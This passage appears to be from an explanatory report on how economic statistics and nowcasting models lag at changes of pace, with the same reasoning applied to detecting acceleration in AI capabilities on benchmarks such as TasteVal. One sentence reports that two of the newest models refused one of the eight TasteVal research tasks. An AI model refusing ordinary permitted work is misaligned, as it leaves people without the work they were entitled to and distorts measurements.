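| Size of payroll revisions | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
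| Correlation between payroll revisions | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| New claims for unemployment benefits | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Chicago Fed National Activity Index | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti index | 0.99 | 0.62 |

New jobless claims are a simple weekly count, and they identify a current recession much better than payroll revisions do. The two best indicators combine many series, including payrolls. Their scores may be too high if the study used present-day versions of the indexes, which include later revisions. None of the indicators is much use for predicting a recession a year ahead.

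All of these results are uncertain because there have been only six recessions since 1979. Researchers disagree on whether revisions were large in 2008 and 2009. Quinlan and Pinheiro, who average the revisions over each quarter, call them small. Decker, who averages the size of revisions to private jobs regardless of direction, finds 0.065% of employment from 2007 to 2009, against 0.028% from 2015 to 2019. Upward and downward revisions cancel out in a quarterly average, which may explain part of the difference. By Decker's measure, revisions were just as large from 2020 to 2025, when the only recession was the brief one in 2020.

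The summer 2025 figures show how hard it is to interpret such a revision at the time. BLS cut its estimate of June job growth from 147,000 to 14,000. Horrigan (2025), who had worked at the bureau for 33 years, argued in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning* that this could be a sign of a weakening labor market. Nearly all of the largest downward revisions had come in or just before a recession, though the 2001 recession was an exception. But he also noted that about 40% of the June revision came from late reports by state and local schools, which have little to do with whether businesses have started to cut jobs.

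### The overcount of 2024–25

BLS announced in September 2025 that it had probably overcounted jobs in March 2025 by 911,000. The final correction, in BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), was 862,000, or 0.5%. In absolute numbers, this was nearly as large as the correction for March 2009.

Many people blamed the birth-death model. Marketplace's *What the “birth-death” model can tell us about the economy* (2025) reported that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had described an "almost predictable overcount" caused by the model. Horrigan took the overcount as evidence that closures were beginning to exceed openings, as in 2009.

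Later evidence doesn't support this explanation. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) attributes the overcount mainly to some firms reporting more jobs to the survey than to the tax authorities, and to firms that didn't answer the survey having fewer jobs than those that did. Decker found that the forecast caused only 14% of the error in private jobs, compared with an average of 82% in the large realignments of 2009, 2010 and 2012. New establishments, net of closures, supplied about half of private job growth in the year to March 2025, the highest share since records began in 1994.

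The forecast's 14% share of the error is probably too low for someone who read the monthly figures as they came out. Decker measured the forecast after BLS had improved it in February 2025, a change that removed more than 200,000 jobs. Adding them back raises the share to roughly 30%, which is still a minority.

BLS used cross-sectional imputation to fill in data for firms that didn't answer, based on the firms that did, but the two groups differed. The differences between survey forms and tax forms aren't caused by missing data. An indicator can therefore be badly wrong for a year even when trend imputation contributes little to the error.

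The forecast still matters a great deal for judging the pace of hiring. It accounted for more than 70% of published private job growth in the year to March 2025. In the year to March 2006, when hiring was much stronger, it equaled about 31% of the growth in all jobs. Imputed jobs are a tiny share of total jobs in both years, but their share of job growth rises as hiring slows. If total growth is 1 million jobs and the forecast supplies 700,000 of them, a forecast that is 30% too high overstates the pace by more than a fifth.

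The Cleveland Fed's analysts also found that past realignments help to predict later ones. An outdated trend would produce persistent errors like these, but so would persistent problems with survey responses. The analysts found no structural break in the size of realignments since 1980, so recent errors don't show that the statistics have become fundamentally less reliable.

### Estimates of output in late 2008

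The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after a quarter ends, before all the data for the quarter's last month are in. Economists use statistical models to estimate GDP even earlier, and these models must also fill gaps in their data.

BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter of 2008 (Advance)* (2009) lists the data the bureau had on January 30, 2009. It had all three months of data on consumer spending on goods, most shipments of business equipment, car sales, federal spending and prices. For construction, aircraft shipments, exports, imports and many inventories, it had only October and November, so it assumed a value for December. The table compares some of these assumptions with the first real figures, published four weeks later in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter of 2008 (Preliminary)* (2009). Amounts are in billions of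 dollars at an annual rate.

| Series | November, as first reported | December, assumed | December, first real figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of goods | 1,166.6 | 1,141.8 | 1,064.7 |
| Imports of goods | 1,795.9 | 1,698.6 | 1,683.5 |
| Change in inventories, nondurable manufacturing | −40.7 | −69.6 | −114.9 |
| Change in inventories, wholesale and retail (excluding vehicles) | −82.3 | −119.9 | −122.5 |
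| Private nonresidential construction | 428.2 | 426.6 | 417.9 |
| Shipments of complete aircraft | 14.3 | 39.6 | 44.5 |

BEA did more than extend the trend. It expected aircraft shipments to recover after a machinists' strike, and they did. It also assumed that exports, imports and construction would keep falling, but it underestimated most of the declines. Exports had dropped by $91 billion in November, and BEA assumed a drop of only $25 billion in December. Repeating the November drop would have given $1,076 billion, much closer to the actual figure. For imports, the same method would have given $1,506 billion, far below the actual $1,684 billion. BEA had no way of knowing whether one month's change was a turning point or noise.

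BEA had assumed a December trade deficit in goods of $557 billion, but the actual deficit was $619 billion. Averaged over the quarter, the $62 billion difference lowers output by about $21 billion, or 0.15% of an economy of about $14 trillion. GDP growth is normally quoted at an annual rate, which multiplies a quarter's change by roughly four, so this one assumption overstated growth by about 0.6 percentage points, leaving price changes aside.

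Up to 2011, BEA lowered its estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2008 at every revision except that of July 2009:

| When published | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| January 30, 2009 | −3.8% |
| February 27, 2009 | −6.2% |
| March 2009 | −6.3% |
| July 2009 | −5.4% |
| July 2010 | −6.8% |
| July 29, 2011 | −8.9% |

The first estimate showed less than half of the fall that BEA reported in 2011. Of the 5.1-point revision, 2.4 points came in February 2009, when real December figures replaced the assumed ones. The assumed values explain only part of those 2.4 points, because BEA also lowered its estimate of consumer spending after new data on gasoline and natural gas and revised figures for retail sales and consumer prices. For wholesale and retail inventories, the December assumption was almost exactly right, while the measured November figure changed from −$82 billion to −$116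 billion.

The largest revision after February 2009, of 2.1 points, came in July 2011, two and a half years after the first estimate. BEA (2011) attributes it to more complete source data, including annual surveys of manufacturers, retailers and service companies, and adds that early data get worse in recessions because some firms close, some leave parts of their survey forms blank and some stop answering. Decker notes that the monthly surveys of retailers and manufacturers behind GDP also can't measure new and closed firms in real time. By February 2026, these surveys had been matched to fuller annual data only up to 2022, whereas the payroll figures had been matched to fuller data up to March 2025.

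The revisions changed the depth of the recession much more than its timing. The 2011 revision raised the total fall in output from 4.1% to 5.1% but left the dates of the contraction unchanged. Even the first estimate for the fourth quarter showed growth dropping from −0.5% to −3.8%, so anyone relying on it would have seen that the economy had worsened.

### The rent data of October 2025

During the October 2025 government shutdown, BLS delayed the September jobs report but carried forward earlier rents for the panel of rented homes it could not survey.

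The error lasted longer than the gap in the data. If the missing panel's rents rose evenly, the index was about 0.24% too low from October 2025 to March 2026, and annual rent inflation was about 0.24 percentage points too low. The index was right again from April. But the annual rate will be about 0.24 points too high from October 2026 to March 2027, because it compares those months with the months when the index was too low. BLS doesn't normally revise the unadjusted index. Readers in late 2026 could easily mistake the error for a rise in rent inflation.

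### Direction, size and duration of the lag

These statistics usually erred toward the old pace, as the formula for filled gaps predicts. The first figures overstated jobs and output in the 2007–2009 recession and understated job growth in the strong years to March 2006 and March 2022, when realignments added 752,000 and 506,000 jobs. The 2024–25 overcount happened without a recession, and the forecast contributed little to it, so a large realignment is not by itself evidence of a lagging trend.

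The payroll survey missed a similar share of job losses in both recessions that the realignments fully cover. In the year to March 2002, employment fell by about 2 million and BLS had overcounted by 313,000, so the survey had shown about 84% of the fall, the same share as in the year to March 2009. The methods differed partly because BLS was still phasing in the birth-death model in 2002. In industries without the model, it used an older adjustment that projected past realignment errors forward, which is also a form of trend imputation. For output, the first estimate showed only 43% of the fall later reported for the worst quarter.

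These shares correspond to short delays. Suppose a government had planned to act once the number of jobs was 4.1 million lower than a year earlier, or about 3% of the total. Losses reached that threshold in January 2009 in the tax records and in February in the survey. They reached 4.8 million in February in the tax records and in March in the survey. The survey's error of 902,000 jobs equaled little more than one month of losses at the pace of early 2009. The survey figures used here include BLS's monthly revisions, so someone relying on the first published figures might have waited slightly longer.

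A slower change would have caused a smaller error but perhaps a longer delay. If jobs fall by 100,000 a month and the forecast overstates the total by 200,000, the survey's total falls to any given level two months late. Because the forecast can account for most of the measured growth when hiring is weak, a gradual slowdown may be harder to date than a crash.

Statistical agencies took much longer to correct the level than the direction. The payroll error became public seven months after March 2009, and BLS corrected it four months later. The GDP estimate for the fourth quarter of 2008 was 2.1 points too high until July 2011. Both corrections depended on fuller sources that arrived later, tax records for jobs and annual surveys for output. AI trackers rarely have a source like this, so an error of the same size could last much longer.

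## Nowcasting models around recessions

Some central banks run models that nowcast GDP growth before BEA publishes its first estimate. These models fill the gaps in their monthly data using both past and current data. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, the New York Fed's model was far more accurate than a guess based on average past growth, but in ordinary times it has been no better.

### How a nowcasting model fills gaps

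*Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) set out the design that most central banks have since followed. The paper used about 200 monthly US series, including production, jobs, prices and surveys of firms. These series come out on different dates, so the data have a "jagged edge", where some series run up to the current month and others stop a month or more earlier.

Most of the series rise and fall together, so a few hidden numbers, called common factors, can summarize them. Economists call this a dynamic factor model. Giannone and colleagues used two factors, but the logic is the same with one. Leaving out constants, the model has two equations:

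factor this month = a × factor last month + shock

value of a series = b × factor + noise

Because *a* is below 1, the effect of a shock fades and each series drifts back to its long-run average. Each series has its own *b*, which measures how strongly it moves with the factor.

The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, then estimates the factor. If last month's estimate was f, the estimate for this month is a × f before any new data arrive. When a series comes in with the value x, the filter updates the estimate:

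new estimate = a × f + K × (x − b × a × f)

The part in brackets is the surprise, which is the difference between the published value and the value the model predicted. K is the weight on the surprise:

K = b × P / (b² × P + V)

Here P is the variance of the factor's estimate before the release, and V is the variance of the noise in the series. For a missing series, Giannone and colleagues set V to infinity. K is then zero, so the estimate stays at a × f, the value implied by the model's past dynamics.

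If every series is missing, the model projects the past forward, as trend imputation does, except that the projection fades towards the average. If some series have arrived, the differences between their values and the model's forecasts change its estimate of the common factor, which changes the filled values of all the other series. The method combines trend and cross-sectional imputation, and the Kalman gain, K, determines how much weight each gets.

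In the ten-series example, four timely series speed up from 10 points a year to 20 while the other six are late. If the factor is the growth rate that all ten share, and the average of the four has a standard error of 3 points as before, the weight on the surprise depends on how much the shared rate has usually changed.

| Typical past change in the shared rate | Weight on the surprise | Rate filled in for the late series | Published pace |
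|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 11 | 14.6 |
| 3 points | 50% | 15 | 17 |
| 6 points | 80% | 18 | 18.8 |

Trend imputation gave a published pace of 14 when the true pace was 20. A model fitted to a calm history does only slightly better at first, because it treats a large change as noise. A model fitted to a turbulent history moves most of the way from 14 to 20 immediately, but it also reacts more to flukes.

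Each week, the New York Fed publishes a breakdown of how new data changed the estimate from its model, the Staff Nowcast. It lists the surprises in the data, multiplies each by its weight, and adds up the results to get the change, as *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) explains. A release that matches the model's prediction doesn't change the estimate, even if the news is bad.

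Early data matter more than precise data. Giannone and colleagues found that the biggest improvement in their model's accuracy came from a group of releases that included the Philadelphia Fed's survey of manufacturers, because these were the first with information about the current month. Industrial production, a direct measurement of output, added nothing because earlier releases already contained the same information. In their test on 1995 to 2004, the model was less accurate during the first month of the quarter than an assumption of constant growth. It became more accurate only when the first jobs report on the quarter arrived, early in the second month.

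### Accuracy in expansions and recessions

Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, tested several kinds of model using only the data available at the time. They found that output growth is much harder to forecast in recessions, and that simple models based on past growth forecast best in expansions.

The New York Fed's model shows the same split in usefulness. *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) compares the model's weekly estimates with the average growth rate since 1970. The bank published the estimates from 2016 on and produced the earlier ones by running the model retroactively on historical data. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) against BEA's second GDP estimate, in percentage points of annual growth.

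| Weeks before BEA's first estimate | Expansions: nowcast | Expansions: past average | 2007–2009 recession: nowcast | 2007–2009 recession: past average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (start of the quarter) | 1.9 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 (middle) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 (end) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 |

From 2002 to 2019, the final nowcast's average squared error was 55% lower than that of the past average. In expansions it was only 2% lower, so nearly all of the advantage came from the seven quarters of one recession. During expansions, the nowcast was less accurate than the past average for most of each quarter because it reacted to noise.

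An earlier study, Siliverstovs (2017), *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, tested a different kind of model, built on twelve monthly indicators, on the years from 1985 to 2011, which included three recessions. In the first week of a quarter, the model's typical error was 3.7 percentage points in recessions and 1.7 in expansions. By the first week of the third month, the recession error had fallen to 1.6, about the same as the expansion error, which hardly changed as data came in.

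The gap closed only when one model used all the indicators together. Shortly after the end of a recession quarter, the best single indicator, a survey of manufacturers' new orders, still had an error of 2.4 points. A simple average of twelve single-indicator forecasts had an error of 3.2 points. Averaging gives uninformative indicators as much weight as informative ones, so the result stays too close to normal growth.

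An indicator that improves nowcasts in recessions can make them worse in expansions. As the only indicator in a model, housing starts reduced the final recession error by 29% compared with a forecast from past GDP alone, but increased the expansion error by 18%. After the 2007–2009 recession, they made growth look much weaker than it was, because home building stayed depressed while the rest of the economy recovered.

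Nowcasts can also register a speed-up. When productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, the Federal Reserve's staff and professional forecasters underestimated GDP growth. The factor model of Giannone and colleagues showed no such bias. However, their test used data as revised by March 2005, which may have made the speed-up easier to see than it was at the time.

### The recession of 2008 and the lag that remained

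According to *Just Released* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, the model's reconstructed nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2008 turned negative in mid-October. This was about a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and three and a half months before BEA's first estimate for the quarter.

The final nowcast was −3.6%, almost the same as BEA's first figure of −3.8%. But BEA later put the fall at −8.9%, so the nowcast captured only about 40% of it. The model learns how monthly data relate to GDP from BEA's published GDP figures, and it uses many of the same early data as BEA's first figure. It can therefore predict that figure very well and still share most of its error.

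In the winter of 2008–09, the payroll survey's forecast for new and closed firms still relied on tax records from March 2008 or earlier. The nowcast lagged less, since its slowest monthly inputs were only weeks behind and its surveys of firms were current. How much of the recession each estimate showed depended largely on what share of the estimate responded to current data.

The nowcast was slower to show the upturn. The recession ended in June 2009, but at the start of July the nowcast for third-quarter growth was still negative. By October 30 it had climbed to 5.1%, according to Siliverstovs's record of the weekly estimates. This overshot BEA's first estimate of 3.5%, which BEA later cut to 2.2%.

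### The pandemic and the New York Fed's new model

In early March 2020, the New York Fed's nowcast of GDP growth gave no sign of a severe recession. It fell steeply from mid-April, and in May it came close to the second-quarter figure that BEA later published, an annualized decline of about 32%.

The nowcast then got worse as more data came in. Siliverstovs's figures imply that its typical error for the first two quarters of 2020 grew from about 5 points eleven weeks before BEA's first estimate to about 13 points in the week the estimate came out. From the end of May, the nowcast kept rising, probably because jobs and output were recovering faster than the model predicted. Each release was a positive surprise, even though output over the whole quarter was still extremely low.

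The pandemic months also distorted the model itself. An ordinary factor model assumes that shocks always come from the same distribution, so a few enormous values can dominate its estimates of how series move together. The New York Fed suspended publication in September 2021, citing the difficulty of estimating the model on such volatile data. Baker, Almuzara and colleagues (2023), in *Reintroducing the New York Fed Staff Nowcast*, announced its return two years later. The new version differs from the old one in several ways:

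- Average growth can drift over time instead of staying fixed.
- The typical size of shocks can change from month to month.
- The model can class a month's shock as an outlier, two to five times the usual size.
- A separate factor, active only from March to September 2020, absorbs the effects of the pandemic.
- The model learns from data back to 1985. The old one used only the latest 15 years.

The new treatment of shocks helps to separate noise from a real change. If one series has several large surprises, the model increases that series' noise variance, which reduces its weight. If many related series have large surprises together, the model increases the variance of the common factor, which raises the weight on all of them. In the ten-series example, this would move the model from the first row of the table towards the last.

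The bank tested the new model on past data. Before the pandemic, its final estimates had a typical error of about 1.4 points against BEA's third GDP estimate, compared with 1.6 for the old model. Its estimates two months before the first GDP release were no better than the old model's.

At the start of the deepest quarter of the 2008 recession, the new model was slower to show the downturn. Its growth estimate rose to 2.7% on October 10 and was still 1.9% a week later, when the old model's estimate had turned negative or was about to. It ended the quarter at −2.6%, a point above the old model's −3.6%. The October peak came from import prices that were lower than the model had predicted, which it treated as a sign of stronger growth. But in autumn 2008, import prices were falling partly because world demand was collapsing. Current data can therefore push a nowcast in the wrong direction if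 the relationship between a series and growth changes.

The new model's more cautious estimates were an advantage in the recovery. Its final estimate for the third quarter of 2009 was 2.5%, much closer to BEA's figures than the old model's 5.1%. On this evidence, the new model gave a later and weaker warning in 2008 but overreacted less in 2009.

The 2020 reconstruction is less useful as evidence because the pandemic factor relies on hindsight. In April 2020, nobody could have known that the disruption would call for a special factor, or that September would be the right month to end it. Even with this factor, the second-quarter estimate fell to −143.1% in early May, after the April payroll figures came out. Output cannot shrink by more than 100%, but a linear model can produce such an estimate because it multiplies the surprise by its weight.

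The final estimate was −36.4%, close to BEA's first figure of −32.9%. But the model's earlier error bars were far too narrow. Its 68% range was about 6.5 points wide after the April update, and the estimate then fell by more than 120 points in a few weeks.

The new model has also been less accurate since the pandemic. Its typical final error from late 2020 to the end of 2022 was 3 points, twice its pre-pandemic level. It estimated growth of 4.1% for the first quarter of 2022, while BEA's first estimate was −1.4%. Handling extreme shocks better did not restore the earlier accuracy.

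### The newest points and a moving trend

Even a series with no missing values has an end-of-sample problem. Analysts judge whether growth is unusually fast or slow by comparing it with a trend. In the middle of a series, they can estimate the trend using data from both sides, but at the end they have only earlier data. Later data then shift the estimated trend, which changes how fast or slow the earlier growth looks by comparison.

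Suppose a series grows at 10 points a year for four half-years and then at 20 for four. An analyst estimates the trend in each half-year by averaging its growth rate with those of the two half-years before it and the two after it. When the later two have not happened yet, the average includes only the current half-year and the two before it.

| Half-year | Growth | Trend, estimated at the time | Gap at the time | Trend, estimated later | Gap later |
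|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last at the old pace) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 14 | −4 |
| 5 (first at the new pace) | 20 | 13.3 | +6.7 | 16 | +4 |
| 6 | 20 | 16.7 | +3.3 | 18 | +2 |

At the time, the fourth half-year looked normal and the fifth looked like a big boom. In hindsight, although the growth figures haven't changed, the fourth looks like a slump and the fifth looks like a smaller boom.

Orphanides and van Norden (2002) found in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* that later revisions to the output gap, the difference between the economy's actual output and its trend, were about as large as the gap itself. Real-time estimates were especially misleading around turning points. Revisions to the published GDP data explained only a minor part of the revisions to the gap. Most came from unreliable estimates of the trend at the end of the sample.

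The Stanford lab's Takeoff Tracker avoids this problem by fitting its baseline only to data up to 2019. The New York Fed's new model instead lets long-run growth drift a little each quarter. The old model had a fixed average growth rate, so after a lasting slowdown it would have kept predicting a return to the old pace. The drifting trend adjusts to such a slowdown, but it has to be estimated from noisy data.

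Suppose that GDP growth usually differs from its trend by 2 percentage points and that the trend usually moves by 0.1 points a quarter. The Kalman filter then shifts its estimate of the trend by about 5% of each surprise, so it needs about 14 quarters to register half of a lasting change. If the analyst assumes that the trend usually moves by 0.5 points, the share rises to 22% and the delay falls to about three quarters. But a single quarter 4 points below trend then lowers the estimated trend by 0.9 points instead of 0.2.

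This made the slowdown in US growth in the early 2000s hard to recognize. Almuzara and colleagues took the idea of a drifting trend from a 2017 study of that slowdown by Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella.

### Models that switch between regimes

A regime-switching model, also called a Markov-switching model, assumes that the economy is in one of two states, expansion or recession, each with its own average growth rate. Because nobody observes the state directly, the model estimates the probability of a recession from the data and updates it every month.

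Suppose an expansion has a 2% chance of ending in any month, and a recession has a 90% chance of lasting another month. Data are bad in 80% of recession months and 16% of expansion months. If the economy is known to be in an expansion, one bad month raises the probability of recession to 9%, a second to 36% and a third to 72%. If growth averages 3% in expansions and −2% in recessions, a model with these two states would then estimate current growth at about −0.6%. A factor model with one fixed average would instead predict a gradual return to that average.

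A recession alarm can respond quickly once evidence accumulates, but it has to wait for that evidence. A rule that signals a recession after two bad months in a row would give a false alarm about once every four years of expansion. Waiting for a third bad month would cut this to about once every 24 years. However, only about half of recessions would start with three bad months in a row, so the stricter rule would often signal a recession more than a month later than the two-month rule.

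In Chauvet and Potter's comparison, a regime-switching factor model was the most accurate in recessions, particularly in predicting when output fell and by how much. Forecasts from the Blue Chip survey of professional economists were roughly as good. According to Siliverstovs, in recessions only these two beat a simple model based on past growth by a statistically meaningful margin. In expansions, no forecast in the comparison did better than the simple model.

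Chauvet and Potter conclude that forecasters would gain a lot from separate models for normal times and for abrupt changes. To choose between them, a forecaster has to know which kind of period the economy is in, which is hardest at a turning point. Siliverstovs questions whether separate models are necessary, because the twelve-indicator model became equally accurate in both phases once it had enough monthly data. The evidence for regime switching is also limited, since the comparison covered 1992 to 2010, which included only two recessions.

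Regime-switching models also base their recession state on past recessions. A change of pace unlike any in the data, such as the collapse of 2020, fits neither the recession state nor the expansion state well.

### Machine learning and language models

Unlike a linear factor model, machine learning methods can represent relationships that change in a crisis. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) tested several on Singapore's GDP, and most typically cut errors by 40% to 60% compared with simple models and a factor model. Singapore is a small, trade-dependent economy, so the gain may not carry over to larger ones.

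A broader review by the same researcher, *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (Attolico, 2025), is more cautious. It reports that factor models are competitive with machine learning in calm periods. In turbulent periods, flexible models tend to stay accurate for longer, but when samples are short and shocks persist, they can do no better than a simple projection of the past. Complex models can also fit the few past crises too closely and then fail in the next one.

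Language models can draw on news as well as statistics. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four models with web search estimate 16 US indicators every hour before their official release. The main test covered releases from December 2025 to May 2026. The models could not have memorized the figures, because they had not been published when the models made their estimates.

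Zhao and colleagues scored the four language models against the median forecast of professional economists, giving more weight to indicators that move share prices. A score of 0 matches the economists, and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three scored somewhat lower. In simulated bets on GDP, three of the four language models did better than GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's nowcasting model, but the New York Fed's model beat them all. The test covered too few months to show how the language models would do at a turning point.

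On April 8, 2026, a government report showed an unexpectedly large drop in gasoline stocks, and the Federal Reserve's minutes warned of inflation risks. That day, GPT-5's estimate of March consumer price inflation rose from about 2.7% to about 3% within hours, and it stayed close to the figure that BLS later published. The New York Fed updates its nowcast once a week, so that nowcast could not have responded as fast to the same news.

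A model that responds quickly can still respond too strongly or too weakly. In a follow-up test in July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a team of agents, in which one agent checked another's work. Measured on a common scale, official figures differed from the economists' forecasts by an average of 0.62. The single agent predicted differences averaging 0.97, got the direction right only 38% of the time and scored −0.080. The team predicted differences averaging 0.26, got the direction right 54% of the time and scored 0.020. The team's caution gave it the better score over two months of ordinary releases, but would probably make it underestimate the fall in a sudden downturn.

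## How soon any indicator can detect a change of pace

Even with complete data, an indicator can't show a change of pace on the day it happens, because the first model released after a speed-up is only slightly above the old trend, and an ordinary model could land there by chance. Detection delay is the time between a change of pace and the date on which an indicator shows it with stated confidence. Better handling of missing data can remove the part of this delay caused by filled gaps, but not the time the change takes to become larger than the noise.

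### The wait with complete data

Suppose that, as in the ten-series example, an index rises 10 points a year and then speeds up to 20. A new model comes out every month with a full set of scores, and the scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. One month after the change, a typical model is 0.8 points above the old trend, far less than the scatter. After six months, a typical model is 5 points above the old trend.

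An analyst fits a line to the models released since the change, and declares a change of pace once the line's slope differs from the old one by two standard errors. To keep the task easy, suppose the analyst knows the old trend exactly and knows when any change would have begun. The standard error of the slope is then:

scatter / √(sum of the squared number of months since the change, over all new models)

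After four releases the sum is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, so the standard error is 0.46 points a month. The pace has risen by 0.83 points a month, or 1.8 standard errors, which isn't quite enough to detect. After five releases the rise is 2.5 standard errors, so detection takes about five months. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other cases.

| Change of pace (points a year) | Scatter (points) | Time between releases | Months to detection |
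|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 2.5 | 1 month | 5 |
| 20 to 10 | 2.5 | 1 month | 5 |
| 10 to 20 | 5 | 1 month | 8 |
| 10 to 15 | 2.5 | 1 month | 8 |
| 10 to 20 | 2.5 | 4 months | 8 |
| 10 to 15 | 5 | 4 months | 20 |

A slowdown takes as long to detect as a speed-up of the same size. Doubling the scatter, halving the change, or cutting the number of releases to a quarter each lengthens the wait by about 60%. Doubling the scatter less than doubles the wait because the gap between the old and new trends widens every month.

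Now suppose that 60% of the index arrives six months late and the tracker fills the gap at the old pace. With the same 2.5-point scatter, the latest vintage shows the doubling after seven months, compared with five without filled gaps. With a 5-point scatter, the wait is ten months with filled gaps and eight without, so filling causes a smaller share of the delay when the tracker is noisier. If the late data never arrive, the wait with the 2.5-point scatter is nine months.

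Real analysts don't know the old trend exactly or when a change might have begun, so they usually have to wait longer than this.

### A simulated speed-up

Nobody knows the true date of a real change of pace, so Ho and colleagues used invented data to test how soon the method behind the original Epoch Capabilities Index would detect one. The simulation has five steps:

1. It creates models with release dates spread over a period such as 2020 to 2030. Their abilities rise in a straight line, with some random noise, until the start of 2027 and then rise several times as fast.
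2. It creates 30 benchmarks that get harder at a steady pace throughout.
3. It gives each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and drops scores that are too close to 0% or 100%.
4. It estimates every model's ability from the remaining scores alone.
5. It fits a line with one bend through the estimates for frontier models, choosing the date of the bend that fits best. If the slope after the bend is more than a set multiple of the slope before it, the program reports an acceleration.

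In the main example, the pace of progress doubled and the program detected the change about three months later. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, detection generally took two to three months.

Noise had the largest effect. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The formula for the slope's standard error predicts a factor of four.

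The share of models that sped up mattered less. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did, so a wait of four months would shrink to about three. The difference is probably small because the program uses only frontier models, and the frontier soon consists of models that sped up.

The size of the speed-up had surprisingly little effect on how soon it could be detected. A fourfold acceleration was detectable only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one, although a larger change should stand out from the noise much sooner. One possible reason is that the simulated benchmarks keep getting harder at the old pace, so models that accelerate sharply soon score close to 100% on most of them, and the program discards those scores.

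The program detected accelerations quickly but also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and length of the data. Suppose an analyst runs the program on 100 datasets, 20 of which contain a real acceleration, and it detects all 20. It will also raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so three in five alarms will be wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend using the program to flag possible accelerations for further study, alongside other evidence.

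The simulation also makes detection easier than it would be in reality in several ways. The change is sudden, whereas a real one may build up over many months. In the monthly-release example, if the pace had climbed evenly from 10 to 20 points over a year, detection would have taken ten months instead of five. Scores are missing at random, while real gaps cluster at the frontier. The simulation also assumes that every model's scores are available at release and that no company holds a model back. Ho and colleagues tested only speed-ups, so the simulation doesn't show how often the method would miss a slowdown or report a false one.

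### A break test on real models

A more careful test has to account for the analyst having searched for the date of the break. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes such a test. TasteVal is a benchmark of how well AI models design AI research experiments and draw conclusions from them. The model under test proposes experiments on eight research problems, and a separate AI agent, the same one every time, writes the code and runs them. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem is the standard.

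Jaffe and Sherburn report two measures for 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. A model that reaches that score in 20 hours when the expert took 40 has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of how long they took to reach.

To look for a break in the compute multiplier, they tried every release date that left at least three models on each side. For each date they fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, on a logarithmic scale, and compared the result with a single line through all of them. The comparison uses the F-statistic of the Chow test, a standard test for whether two periods follow different trends:

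F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of models in the fit. Here n is 17, because the fit leaves out three models that were not at the frontier. A large F means that the second line reduces the error by much more than would be expected by chance.

The largest F was 26.5, for December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The highest of many F values tends to be large even when there is no break, so Jaffe and Sherburn generated 3,000 artificial series by adding randomly reshuffled errors to the single line, then repeated the search for a break on each. Fewer than one in 1,000 produced an F as large as the real one (p < 0.001). The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months after it (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months).

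The same search on the performance multiplier also peaked at December 11, 2025, but with an F of only 7.2 and a p-value of 0.12, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend, which doubles every 14.6 months. If they had picked that date in advance, a textbook F-test would have given a p-value of about 0.008, which most analysts would call strong evidence. The p-value of 0.12 is higher because it accounts for the search. With 17 models, it doesn't rule out a smaller change of pace.

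So the same model runs show a sharp speed-up on one measure and no statistically significant speed-up on the other. Models may have become much quicker at reaching a good result without their final results improving any faster. A report of a change of pace is therefore unclear unless it names the quantity that changed.

Filled gaps had almost no effect here, because Jaffe and Sherburn ran the models themselves. Two of the newest models refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring every model on the other seven barely changed the results. The date of the break is still uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeatedly resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell on December 11 in only 48% of the samples, and on the release date of GPT-5.4 in another 20%.

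Someone following the benchmark live would also have had a substantial wait. The test can consider a date as a possible break only once there are at least three later models. Without the two newest models, 82% of the resampled datasets still showed a break, compared with at least 91% in the other variations that Jaffe and Sherburn tried. The evidence was fairly strong before those two models came out and became stronger with them.

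### Fixed and moving baselines

A test for a change of pace also needs a baseline trend, and some AI companies' safety policies depend on one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the points at which three companies would treat automated AI research as a serious new risk.

| Company and date of policy | Change that crosses the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
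| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time, for several months | "equivalent progress in 2024" |
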